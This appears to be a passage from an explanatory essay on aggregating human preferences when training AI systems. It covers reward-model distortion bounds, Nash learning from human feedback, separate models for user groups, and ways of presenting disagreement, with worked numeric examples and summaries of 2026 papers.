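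Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, however many people take part. This means that no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the best possible average. They also prove that the distortion of Bradley–Terry fitting is at most about 5.5 when there is no limit on how far training can change the system.

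The results are much worse when the system must stay close to its original behaviour. Suppose two people in 10,000 get 1 unit of satisfaction from answer B and none from A or C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, and people almost never choose their least favourite answer over their favourite. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two answers, and C almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does because of its few supporters, so the reward model gives B a higher score than A. This is harmless if the system can choose C, but if it originally produced C so rarely that training cannot make C common, it will choose B over A, and average satisfaction will be 0.0002 instead of 0.1. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially as people's choices become more reliable.

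These are worst cases, and they do not show how much satisfaction people lose with existing AI systems. They do support Sen's view that missing information is a large part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, one comparison per person is not enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but two are. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that comparisons do not reveal people's reasons or let people distinguish what they personally like from what they think would be good for the public.

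### Training towards a policy that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does without scores. It trains the system towards a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no other policy beats by majority. To compare two policies, we draw one answer from each and ask what share of people prefer the first. The method looks for an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the system, each trained to produce the answer that more people prefer.

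In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium gives each option a probability of one third. Against income, for example, this mixture wins half of the comparisons overall, because it ties when it produces income, loses by two to one when it produces health and wins by two to one when it produces environment. If the majorities differ in size, so do the probabilities. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. The equilibrium then gives A a probability of one third, B one half and C one sixth. C gets the smallest share despite its large win over A, because B has the largest share and beats C.

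The method avoids Arrow's theorem because it does not produce a ranking. It also achieves the best possible distortion, about 2.34 in the earlier illustration, regardless of which pairs people compare or how close the system must stay to its original behaviour. But the developers no longer have a single objective. No score measures how good an answer is, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

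Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority views, but they also prove that it happens only when no answer beats all the others. For the nine citizens, the equilibrium is to choose health every time, although only two of them rank it first. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the other 49% never get theirs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers another way of mixing: picking a person at random and following their preferences. This would give the nine citizens income four times in nine, environment three times and health twice. The paper proves that, in a linear setting, a single model can have the same expected effect on people's welfare as this lottery.

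*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that Nash learning optimises against the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic an aim for a system that has no opponent. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the equilibrium, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. A country that drew its objective by lot would also have to live with the result for years, whereas a chatbot can mix its answers over millions of conversations.

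### Separate models for separate groups

Developers can also stop looking for one policy that suits everyone. Suppose half of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any policy that treats everyone alike then gives an average value of 0.5. If developers can tell which group each user belongs to, they can give everyone the answer they value at 1. Separate reward models describe the three-group cycle correctly, because each group has a consistent ranking that scores can represent. Combining the three models in equal parts reproduces the 67% majorities.

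*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, where one user might be young, a coffee expert and a parent. Its method learns one policy that adapts to each user's groups and provably gives every group the same guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the system is free to choose, the distortion for that group approaches 1, which means no loss.

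The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion here compares a group's satisfaction with what the best fixed mix of coffees would give it. Under the new method, the worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08. Ordinary Nash learning scored 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving all four coffees equally often. Training on the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data.

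Separate models avoid combining preferences across groups, but Arrow's theorem still applies within each group if its members disagree. Someone must also decide which groups to recognise. Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that a system tailored to each user could reinforce what that user already believes. For a national objective, the bigger problem is that people have to share the result. Everyone can drink a different coffee, but a region that has money for only one project must choose between the motorway commuters want and the wetland everyone else wants.

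### Stating disagreement openly

A system can also report that people disagree instead of settling the matter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and distinguishes three aims. A system can present the range of views people hold, adopt a particular view when a user asks for it, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would. For the three groups in the cycle, the first aim means explaining the case for income, health and environment, and the third means naming each as the best goal a third of the time.

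Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can then recognise disagreement from a wide spread, whereas a single score does not distinguish indifference from conflict. But this requires comparisons that contain information about disagreement. If each person compares only one pair, a population split evenly between two strong preferences can produce the same data as one in which everyone is indifferent.

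Presenting several views avoids Arrow's theorem because it doesn't require a collective ranking or choice. Developers still decide which views to include and whose opinions to count, and they may leave out a view that few people hold. This approach works when someone asks a chatbot about a carbon tax, since the chatbot can explain the main positions and let the user judge. A finance ministry could publish the same summary, but it would still have to set a rate.
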